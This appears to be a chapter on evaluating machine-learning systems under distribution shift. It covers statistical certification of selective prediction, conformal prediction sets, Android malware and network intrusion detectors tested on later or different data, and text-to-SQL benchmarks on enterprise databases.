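To certify a system, the company first fixes the model, the score and the threshold. It then takes a fresh random sample of queries, labels the ones that the system accepts, and counts the errors. Let n be the number of accepted answers, E the number of errors among them, α the highest error rate the company will tolerate, and γ the risk it will take of certifying a system that is worse than that. The system passes if

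P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E) ≤ γ.

The left side is the probability of seeing E errors or fewer in n answers if the true error rate were exactly α. With no errors, it equals (1 − α)ⁿ. If α and γ are both 5%, the smallest sample that can pass is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. So if the company checks 59 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, it can have 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With one error it needs 93 answers, and with four it needs 181.

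The 95% describes the procedure, which would pass at most one in twenty systems whose true error rate is above 5%. The certificate doesn't mean that each answer has a 95% chance of being right, since some kinds of query may be much harder than others.

The company will usually want the lowest threshold that passes, because that gives the most coverage. But if it tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps any that passes, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. Priye and colleagues avoid this by using separate planning data to choose a starting threshold and a list of lower ones. They test the thresholds in that order, stop at the first failure, and use the last one that passed. The company can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has probability at most γ however long the list is.

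A good system can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 2%, it has a 30% chance of giving 59 correct answers in a row. With 181 answers and up to four errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to 70%. For a precision target of 90%, Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 accepted answers to have an 80% chance of passing. If the company wants separate guarantees for 50 groups of queries, all holding at once with 95% confidence, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407. A true error rate close to the 10% limit therefore increases the number of answers needed far more than making many guarantees does.

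A stricter target can also leave the system little to do. In another test, a language model chose which software tool to call. The researchers could certify all its calls when the target was 70%, but only 79% of them when it was 80% and 17% when it was 90%. On another collection of queries, they treated 18 types of request separately and aimed for 90% precision. Even the method with the highest coverage certified answers to only about 39% of queries. About 13 of the 18 types had no certified answers, so customers with those requests would always have to wait for a person.

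### More queries that the system can't answer

The certificate assumes that the labelled sample and the live queries come from the same distribution. CLINC150 breaks this assumption. Out-of-scope queries make up 6.25% of the pool the researchers used for certification but 18.18% of the official test set, which *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes as 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries.

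Like the PPV of the lender's model, the system's precision can fall just because the mix of cases changes. For example, a system might accept 90% of in-scope queries and get 98% of those right, but also accept 60% of out-of-scope queries and get them all wrong. With 1,500 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries, it gives 1,410 answers, of which 1,323 are right, so its precision is 94%. If the mix changes to 700 in-scope and 300 out-of-scope, it gives 810 answers, of which 617 are right, and its precision falls to 76%.

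Priye and colleagues found a similar fall when they raised the share of out-of-scope queries to 30%. This change is a label shift, because the queries within each class stayed the same. With the old threshold, precision fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90.

They then matched the labelled sample to the new mix by randomly discarding queries from the class that had become rarer, and certified the system again. To raise the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30%, a company can keep every out-of-scope query but only about 16% of the others, which leaves about a fifth of its labels. In the experiment, this restored precision to 0.935, but the system answered only 45.5% of the queries.

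That correction used the true proportions, which a company wouldn't normally know. When the researchers estimated them with a classifier, coverage was higher, at 0.687, but precision was 0.867, below the target. Per 1,000 queries, using the estimated proportions gave about 232 more answers than using the true ones, and more than a quarter of the extra answers were wrong. Labelling a few hundred recent queries to measure the out-of-scope share therefore seems a better use of a company's time than refining the classifier.

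### The same queries with different correct answers

Outcome shift is harder to repair. For example, a bank might move replacement cards to a different team, which changes the correct destination for those queries even though customers write the same things. Reweighting by the inputs can't help, because the old and new queries have the same distribution and every weight is therefore 1.

Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning a fraction of the system's confident, correct answers into errors. They then set a new threshold using fresh labels from the changed queries. The table compares the result with the two corrections for label shift.

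| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of queries out of scope | Reweighting with the true proportions | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of queries out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | New threshold from fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | New threshold from fresh labels | None certified | 0 |

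At 5%, the fresh labels restored the guarantee, but coverage fell by about half. At 10%, the system failed certification in every repetition, probably because of how the researchers built the shift. If one in ten confident answers is wrong at every threshold, no threshold can bring the error rate below the 10% limit. The company would have to retrain the model, since a new threshold only helps when the score can still separate right answers from wrong ones.

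Monitoring was usually too slow to catch small shifts before customers received extra wrong answers. The researchers' monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If it labelled 5% of those probes, it had about 100 labels, and the shift would have added only two or three errors among them.

### Returning a set of possible intents

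A selective model gives one answer or none. Split conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on part of the labelled data, and choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. One minus the model's probability for y is a common choice.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, and calculate the score of each one's true label.
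3. Sort these scores, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that number is greater than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new input x, return every label y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 19 labelled queries and α at 10%, q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every intent that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. A customer who writes that a card "doesn't work" might be asked to choose between reporting a declined payment and ordering a replacement.

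The guarantee comes from the ranks of the scores. If the new query comes from the same distribution as the 19 old ones, the score of its true intent is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds even for a poor model, though its sets are larger. The cases only have to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

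Statisticians call this probability coverage, which differs from the share of queries that a selective model answers. If a company answers automatically whenever the set contains a single intent, 90% coverage doesn't guarantee that 90% of those answers will be right. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets contain several intents and always include the right one. The other 500 sets, with one intent each, can then be wrong 100 times without breaking the guarantee, which would give the automatic answers a precision of 80%. To guarantee that precision, the company has to certify the single-intent answers directly.

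### Weighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely, because some kinds of input have become more common. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this with the same importance weights, w(x), that analysts use to estimate a model's accuracy. For a new input x, the threshold q(x) is the smallest calibration score q that satisfies

(sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration cases with scores up to q) / (sum of w(xᵢ) over all calibration cases + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

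If no calibration score satisfies it, the threshold is infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

The correction can make the sets much larger. Suppose there are 19 labelled queries, 15 from established customers and four from new ones, and the four have the highest scores. With the weights from the churn example, 0.625 for established customers and 2.5 for new ones, the 19 queries have a total weight of 19.375. A query from an established customer brings the total to 20, and the queries scoring at or below the threshold must make up at least 90% of that, or 18. This raises the threshold from the 18th score to the 19th, the highest. A query from a new customer brings the total to 21.875, and 90% of that is 19.69, more than the combined weight of the 19 labelled queries, so the system has to return every intent.

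Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, note that this guarantee requires the ratio of frequencies to be known. A simpler option for label shift is to calculate a separate threshold for each class from that class's own cases. Each threshold remains valid because the scores within a class keep their distribution. Neither method deals with outcome shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on the model's predictions for unlabelled target inputs. Their guarantee depends on a limit on how far the inputs within each class have shifted, and the method returns larger prediction sets.

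### Moving a threshold to another domain

Two studies moved thresholds between domains to test whether a company's old threshold still works when customer queries change.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, built a filter for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out when they solve problems. A scoring model rates each step's risk of error, and the filter keeps the steps that come before the first rating above a threshold. The aim is that at most 5% of the shortened traces contain an error. The researchers choose the highest threshold for which

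(1 + number of calibration traces with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ 5%.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new trace is a failure, so the method needs at least 19 calibration traces. When calibration and test problems were of the same kind, errors remained in 4.3% of traces for arithmetic expressions and 5.1% for GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. When the researchers fitted the scoring model and threshold on arithmetic and applied them to the word problems, errors remained in 14.8% of traces, nearly three times the 5% limit. When they fitted them on the word problems and applied them to arithmetic, errors remained in 5.1%.

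The 5.1% is weak evidence that the threshold carried over. Only 8.3% of the arithmetic traces contained an error, so a filter that kept everything would have exceeded the 5% target by 3.3 points. A threshold can also fail within the same domain if the mix of cases changes. When the researchers pooled both kinds of problem, traces with ten or more steps had an error rate of 9.7% after filtering, while shorter ones stayed below 5%. If long traces became more common, the overall rate would rise above the limit.

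In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer for medical summaries written by a language model. One part shows clinicians source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. It is allowed to miss, on average, at most 15% of the important omissions in a document. The researchers calibrated it on each of five collections of documents and applied the resulting thresholds to the other four. It stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 transfers. In the other, from private discharge summaries to notes on hospital stays, it missed 15.5%.

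This better result comes largely from a wide safety margin. The thresholds missed only about 2% to 10% of the omissions in the collections on which the researchers had calibrated them, because the method requires 95% confidence that the true average is within the limit. The reasoning filter controls only the average over possible calibration samples, so its error rate can be much closer to its limit. The wider margin means more reading for clinicians, since the layer showed them between 26% and 72% of the source sentences. No guarantee applied after any of the 20 moves.

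Another part of the same system flags unsupported statements in the summary. Like the reasoning filter, it controls an average. Its limit is also 15%, applied to the share of documents with an unsupported statement that it fails to flag. This share was 12.7% when the researchers split the documents at random, but 17.5% when they calibrated the system on short discharge documents and tested it on long ones. The system has more chances to miss something in a longer document.

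The guarantee also depends on who supplies the labels. Bedi and colleagues had used a language model to decide which omissions were important. When two clinicians labelled 15 conversations between doctors and patients, the system missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. The sample is small, but a company whose staff disagree about what a query means could have the same problem.

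### How many new labels a useful guarantee needs

A guarantee for the average query can hide an intent that the system almost always gets wrong. Han and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on clip art and tested it on photographs of the same 65 kinds of object. The sets of labels it predicted contained the right one for 98.1% of photographs overall, but for only 19.2% in the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class, still using clip art, raised the worst class's rate to 86.4% and increased the average set from 1.6 labels to 3.3. In a second test, which went from sketches to photographs with 345 classes, the same change improved the worst class but lowered the average rate for the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. The sets also became almost three times as large. The thresholds calibrated on the original images were not enough on their own to predict which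 result would occur.

Han and colleagues therefore ask how many target labels a company needs for a guarantee that holds in every class. Validity alone requires no labels, because a system that always returns all 150 intents always includes the correct one. A useful system also needs each class's threshold to be close to the lowest valid one.

They prove that unlabelled target data can't generally provide this, for much the same reason that such data can't determine a churn model's accuracy. Suppose a bank launches an app and many customers start to mention it. Their queries might be about logging in or about payments, and the text is the same either way. The sets have to include the login intent to be valid if the queries are about logging in, but including it makes the sets larger than necessary if they aren't. A method without labels that is valid in both cases must therefore produce unnecessarily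 large sets in one of them.

With labels, the first hurdle is to get any finite threshold at all. For K classes, with the right label in the set at least 1 − α of the time in every class and a confidence of 1 − δ, the number of labels needed per class is at least

m = ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α).

The reasoning is similar to that for the 59 answers. The highest of m scores is too low a threshold only if all m scores fall below the lowest valid threshold, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Dividing δ by the number of classes makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once. With 60 classes, 90% inclusion and 95% confidence, each class needs m = 74 labels. A class with fewer labels gets an infinite threshold, so the system includes it in every set.

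The sets are still large just above this minimum. Han and colleagues compared the guaranteed sets with sets from ordinary calibration in a test on recognising 60 human actions performed by new people. Ordinary calibration used the same target labels but offers no joint guarantee for all classes. The guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, 2.9 times with 99 and 2.25 times with 149. With 19 labels per class, ordinary calibration did worse on the weakest tenth of classes than the old source thresholds (75.7% against 79.3%), and it overtook them only at about 42 labels per class. A company that replaces its thresholds after labelling only a few queries per intent could therefore get worse results on its weakest intents.

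For sets close to the smallest valid size, the number of labels needed per class grows in proportion to ln(K)/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the threshold. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many labels. Han and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case.

For CLINC150's 150 intents, the formula requires at least 83 labels per intent, or 12,450 in total. If one query in 1,000 concerns a particular intent, staff would have to read about 83,000 random queries to find 83 examples of it. If the company guaranteed the error rate for each of the ten domains instead, it would need at least 57 labels per domain, or 570 in total, but a failing intent could then go unnoticed among the others in its domain.

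## Testing a malware detector on later malware

Unlike customers writing queries, people who write malicious software (malware) have a reason to mislead the model, because they earn nothing from programs that detectors block. They keep changing their programs until enough get past the detectors, so the target domain changes partly in response to the models used in it.

Harmless programs change as well. *DRMD* (2025) describes how developers keep adding features to ordinary Android apps, while malware increasingly resembles those apps. Security researchers call the combined effect concept drift, using the term to cover changes in the inputs as well as outcome shift.

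Developers can test a detector only on malware that already exists. Its writers were trying to evade the detectors of their day, and they may respond differently to a new one once many people use it. Even a careful test on past malware may therefore overestimate how well the detector will work.

### The fall in a realistic test

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors had reached 0.99 when Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined how researchers had tested them. F1 combines precision with recall, another name for sensitivity (here, the share of malware that the detector flags):

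F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.6.

The researchers took 129,728 apps dated from 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a research archive that collects apps from Google Play and other stores. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs, about 13% of the archive, which probably made the test easier than real use. About 10% of their sample was malware, within the 6% to 19% range of estimates for Android.

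The test covered three detectors. Drebin adds up weighted features of an app's code, such as the permissions it requests. MaMaDroid classifies an app by the pattern of calls between its functions, using a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote. The third is a neural network that takes the same inputs as Drebin.

Under cross-validation, which mixes apps from all three years, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The neural network did best in this test, with 0.64, and MaMaDroid did worst, although its developers had reported 0.99.

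### Three rules for the test data

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

Cross-validation breaks the rule on age because it splits the data at random, regardless of when each program appeared. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a detector trained on one variant will often recognise the others. A random split is likely to put some members of every family in the training data, but a detector in use has to detect families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. The cross-validation score therefore partly measures how well the detector recognises relatives of malware it has already seen.

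Researchers tend to break the rule on matching periods when they get malware and harmless apps from different sources. If the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a model can separate them by looking for Android functions introduced in between. It then seems to detect malware, but it fails when both kinds of app are new because it has only learned to tell old apps from new ones.

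The table shows F1 scores under different set-ups. The training and test data contained 10% malware except in the last row.

| Set-up | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All years mixed (cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test includes apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 |
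| Correct dates, but 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The high scores in the last row mean very little. If 90% of the test apps are malware, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. With 10% malware, the same detector has an F1 of 0.18. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested the two models from the last row on data with 10% malware, their scores fell to 0.45 and 0.30. As with the lender's model, precision falls when positive cases are rarer.

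Breaking a rule doesn't always raise the score. In a longer version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Taking malicious and harmless apps from different periods lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 and left the neural network's almost unchanged. A score from mismatched periods may therefore be too high or too low, so subtracting a few points can't correct it.

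### Area under time

A single F1 for a two-year test doesn't show whether the detector got worse during it. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 separately for each month and summarise the results as the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

Suppose the monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. They add up to 2.10, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

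The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.70, so the AUT can't distinguish a detector that is failing from one that is improving. It can also hide differences between detectors. Over the 48 test months in Kan and colleagues' data, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and the neural network 0.49, but their yearly figures differed:

| Year of testing | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.69 |
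| Second | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.37 |

So the neural network's advantage in the 2018 study didn't last. The first row, where Drebin was slightly ahead, matters most to a company that retrains its detector every year.

Kan and colleagues found that detectors declined less outside Android. A detector of malicious Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files had 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. But ten weeks may be too short to show much drift. The Windows test also counted a program as malware only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, which may have left out the malware that is hardest to recognise.

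### Retraining, selective labelling and rejection

The most thorough response to drift is to label every new app each month and retrain the detector on all the data. A second response takes less work: label only the apps for which the detector's predictions are least certain, since these should be the most useful for correcting it. The third is rejection, a form of selective prediction in which the detector does not classify apps unlike those it was trained on and leaves them in quarantine for a person to examine. Kan and colleagues compared the three responses over 48 months.

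| Response | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined (Drebin / network) | AUT, Drebin | AUT, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Reject unfamiliar apps | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
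| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Fewer than 2,000 labels raised Drebin's AUT by 0.14, and labelling the other 199,500 or so apps added only another 0.16. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of each month's apps in this study would take about half a day, while labelling all of them would take 52 days.

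An app store receives many more apps than the study used. *DRMD* cites an estimate of up to 10,000 submissions a day to Google Play, so examining even 1% would mean 100 a day, more than the 80 that staff could examine. Perhaps a few dozen well-chosen labels a month would help just as much with more apps, but the study didn't vary the number of labels separately from the percentage of apps labeled.

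Rejection requires no labels for retraining, but someone has to deal with the quarantined apps. Drebin rejected about one app in seven. Examining them all would take nearly three times as much work as labelling the least certain 5%, for a much smaller improvement. Rejection did better over the first two years, when it gave the neural network an AUT of 0.78, about the same as labelling 25% of apps. It can also reduce performance, as in the 2018 study, where it lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. Rejection seems most useful as a temporary measure while a company waits for labels, especially if staff then retrain the detector on the quarantined apps they have examined.

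Only the test data needs a realistic share of malware, so developers can also change the share in the training data. Training MaMaDroid on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels. But it also raised the number of harmless apps flagged over the two test years from 274 to 4,160.

If a company retrains only on recent apps, the detector may forget older malware. This matters because security companies still see old malware circulating years after it first appeared, according to *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025). *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes MADAR, a method that limits forgetting by adding some typical and some unusual old programs to each round of training. *CITADEL* (2025) instead tries to reduce the number of labels needed by training on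 unlabelled apps as well as a few that staff have labelled.

### Twelve years of Android apps

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran the longest test so far. They collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, which had the highest F1 on apps from the training years.

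| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the drop in performance came from missed malware, while false alarms became slightly rarer. We would expect this pattern if malware authors were adapting to detectors, but new malware families also appear for other reasons, such as new kinds of fraud.

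The F1 scores are harder to interpret because the collection doesn't follow the rule on a realistic share of malware. Haque and colleagues aimed for half malware, to include more families, and ended up with about 37%. With the same error rates and 10% malware, the first F1 would be about 0.88 instead of 0.975, so the table overstates the fall. The share also varies from year to year. F1 fell sharply in 2017 and 2024, when the collection had little malware, and a low share reduces precision even if the detector is no worse. The percentage of malware missed doesn't depend on how much malware is in the collection, and it still rose from under 2% to 64%.

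The decline also depends on the collection of apps. In a similar test on APIGraph, a set of apps from 2012 to 2018, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed at about 0.68. Chow and colleagues compared APIGraph with a second collection, Transcendent, over the same years. Both collections follow all three rules, yet five detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph.

One possible reason is that APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 antivirus programs flag it, against four for Transcendent, so its malware may be easier to recognise. The two collections also date apps differently, and without trustworthy dates nobody can be sure that a test follows the rule on age. APIGraph uses the day someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, while Transcendent uses a date stored in the app's code. Kan and colleagues also used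 the stored date, after finding that it matched the VirusTotal date for all 25,000 apps they checked. Chow and colleagues consider the stored date unreliable because attackers can alter it and newer Android development tools remove it by default. They recommend using the date on which a store published the app.

A different kind of detector may lose accuracy more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that classifies apps by their behaviour when run, without training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of one conventional detector, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. However, the new system's recall dropped to about 77% in 2021, partly because some apps did nothing harmful while they were being monitored. The comparison may also favour the new system. If the language model's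 training text was more recent than the test apps, it could have included descriptions of the malware being tested, which would break the rule on age. Testing the system on malware that appeared after the language model was trained would settle this.

### Intrusion detectors on another network

Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, face the same drift over time and can also fail when a company moves them to another network. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tested transfer between two public collections of labelled traffic, UNSW and CIC. A boosted-tree model had an F1 of about 0.997 when the training and test data came from the same collection. It scored 0.81 when trained on UNSW and tested on CIC, but only 0.07 in the opposite direction. A team that had tried only the first direction would have concluded that the detector transferred fairly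 well.

Even the 0.81 depended on which features the model used. The researchers removed features that might reveal the answer only within one collection, and they tried three versions of the UNSW model:

| Features removed | F1 on UNSW, all three versions | F1 on CIC |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| More | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| Most (29 features left) | 0.997 | 0.81 |

The UNSW scores didn't predict which version would work on CIC. Removing more features didn't consistently improve detection on CIC either, since the middle version missed 98.5% of the attacks.

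*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a simple example of such a feature, the destination port, a number that shows which service on the receiving computer the traffic is for. On one widely used dataset, models could reach high accuracy from the port alone. They had learned which services the attacks in that dataset targeted, and attackers on another network may choose different ones.

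Datasets in the same format can differ just as much. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports on a detector trained on CICIDS-2017 and tested on CICIDS-2018. Its F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.606, its AUROC was 0.53, and it found only 6.4% of the attacks. The F1 of 0.606 is misleading and must be an average that includes normal traffic, because a detector that finds 6.4% of attacks can't have an F1 above about 0.12 on attacks, even with perfect precision.

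Better modelling has so far closed little of this gap. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) fed the model the traffic of each communication session together. This improved macro F1 on another network by at most 0.056, and differences between the networks remained the main obstacle. The paper recommends testing a detector on the target network before using it there, or adapting it with some of that network's data.

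## Moving database-query systems from public tests to company data

Like an intrusion detector, a system for querying a company's database in plain English can score well on public data and still do badly on the company's own data. Such a system uses a language model to translate questions into SQL, the language most databases use, a task known as text-to-SQL. Tests of this task usually measure execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same results as a reference query.

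### From Spider to BEAVER

Spider dates from 2018. According to *GROUND* (2026), it has 10,181 questions about 200 databases and requires models to handle databases they haven't seen before. By 2024, systems based on GPT-4 answered 91.2% of its questions correctly.

BIRD followed in 2023, with larger databases, messier values and hints that explain special terms. Its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists early scores of about 40% for ChatGPT and 55% for GPT-4, compared with 93% for data engineers and database students.

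*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set 632 tasks on databases from business applications such as Google Analytics and Salesforce. The best agent, which could explore the database and revise its queries, completed 21.3% of them. In a version where the system only writes a query, the best score was 5.7%.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz et al., 2024) uses private data from an academic institution, a research laboratory's computer cluster and a residential facility. None is a typical company, but their databases grew out of daily operations, as a company's do. Security rules limited access to one month of query records, which yielded 254 usable queries. The current release adds 8,874 synthetic queries that recombine patterns from the real ones. GPT-5.2 drafted these and experts checked them. The best method averaged 8.2% on the real queries and 9.5% on the synthetic ones, so the synthetic queries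 don't seem to make the test harder.

| Average | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables per database | 5 | 7 | 53 | 102 |
| Columns per database | 26 | 73 | 804 | 869 |
| Words and symbols per reference query | 22 | 37 | 145 | 317 |

Scores on Spider are now close to the maximum. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (October 2026), one model answered 92.6% of 983 questions correctly. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that Google has the leading score on BIRD, though Google had not yet published a paper on the system. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes the third-highest entry on the official Spider 2.0 leaderboard.

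| Test version | System and model | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD leaderboard | Gemini-SQL2, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 80.0% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow (547 questions) | QUVI-3 with Gemini 3 Pro preview | June 2026 | 94.2% |
| BEAVER, current release | ReFoRCE with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2026 | 11.4% |

In November 2026, *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still gave 10.8%, from ReFoRCE with GPT-5.2, as the state of the art on BEAVER.

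Spider 2.0 and BEAVER have databases with similar numbers of columns, so the gap between 94% and 11% needs explaining. Part of it comes from differences between the systems. ReFoRCE scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0-Snow with OpenAI's o3, while Kim and colleagues used a newer model and wrote a description of every database for it. BEAVER's queries are also longer, and each of its tables can join with about ten others, which creates more opportunities for error. Developers have also had more practice on Spider 2.0. XLANG Lab announced on its *Spider 2.0* leaderboard page in December 2024 that all the questions and answers would be public.

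### One question on a university's data

One BEAVER question concerns the ten departments with the most subject units in the school of humanities, arts and social sciences, and the courses taught in large rooms in the Stata building. In a database like those in Spider, there might be a table called "rooms" with columns for building, area and course. In the institution's warehouse, the system has to do the following:

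1. Find five relevant tables among 97, with names such as FCLT_ROOMS and SIS_SUBJECT_CODE.
2. Work out that FCLT_ROOM_KEY in one table matches MEET_PLACE in another. The database doesn't declare this link.
3. Discover what "Stata building" means. The rooms table contains only building keys, so the system has to look in a separate table, find the Ray and Maria Stata Center and add the condition FCLT_BUILDING_KEY = 32.
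4. Calculate one intermediate result for departments and another for rooms, then combine them. The reference query has six joins and runs to more than 100 lines.

The query must also use the right SQL dialect. This warehouse came from an Oracle system, while the other two used MySQL. For example, Oracle limits a result to ten rows with FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY, while MySQL uses LIMIT 10.

At a company, the right answer may also depend on who asks. If a department's administrator can see only that department's records, the correct result contains only that department, and a query that returned all ten departments would break the access rules. *GROUND* points out that Spider and BIRD don't measure whether queries follow such rules or use a company's approved metrics and required filters.

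### What a stronger model can work out

The database contains the key for the Stata building, so a model that explores the database well enough can find the key without help. It can also test a possible join by checking whether the values in two columns overlap. SQL dialects are publicly documented, and models differ widely in how well they handle them. *UniQL* (2026) tests the same questions in Hive, MySQL, Oracle and PostgreSQL. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 59% in one dialect and 34% in another. In the second, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 64%.

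Better models could also overcome much of BEAVER's difficulty. ReFoRCE, averaged over seven models, answered 32.0% of the simple questions that used the institutions' own terms, but only 7.2% of the complex questions that didn't. When Chen and colleagues supplied the right tables, columns and joins, ReFoRCE's overall accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.9%. Adding the meanings of special terms and a breakdown of each question raised it to 25.9%. Of 275 wrong queries that various methods wrote with such help, 47% had structural errors, such as grouping rows incorrectly. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so later ones may do considerably better.

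A stronger model still can't discover a definition that nobody has recorded. Suppose two companies have identical tables, but one calls a customer active if they ordered something in the last 90 days and the other if their contract hasn't expired. The question "How many active customers do we have?" has a different answer at each company, and the available data can't show which answer is right for which company, just as it couldn't show the churn model's accuracy.

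BIRD's results suggest that such information remains valuable as models improve. The hints raised ChatGPT's score from 27% to 39% in 2023 and an IBM system's from 57% to 68% in 2024. Some of the hints may have contained facts that a better model could have found in the data.

A company can supply definitions through a semantic layer, which describes its data in business terms. Kim and colleagues' layer gives each measure a readable name, a description and the exact calculation behind it, and records how tables join. Their agent requests data by these names, and ordinary software translates the request into SQL that the agent can build on. They didn't report a run of the same model without the layer, so its contribution to the 94.2% is unknown. They also warn that people who improve the descriptions while looking at test questions may write the answers into them. The system correctly answered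 only ten of the 18 questions whose databases originated in Snowflake.

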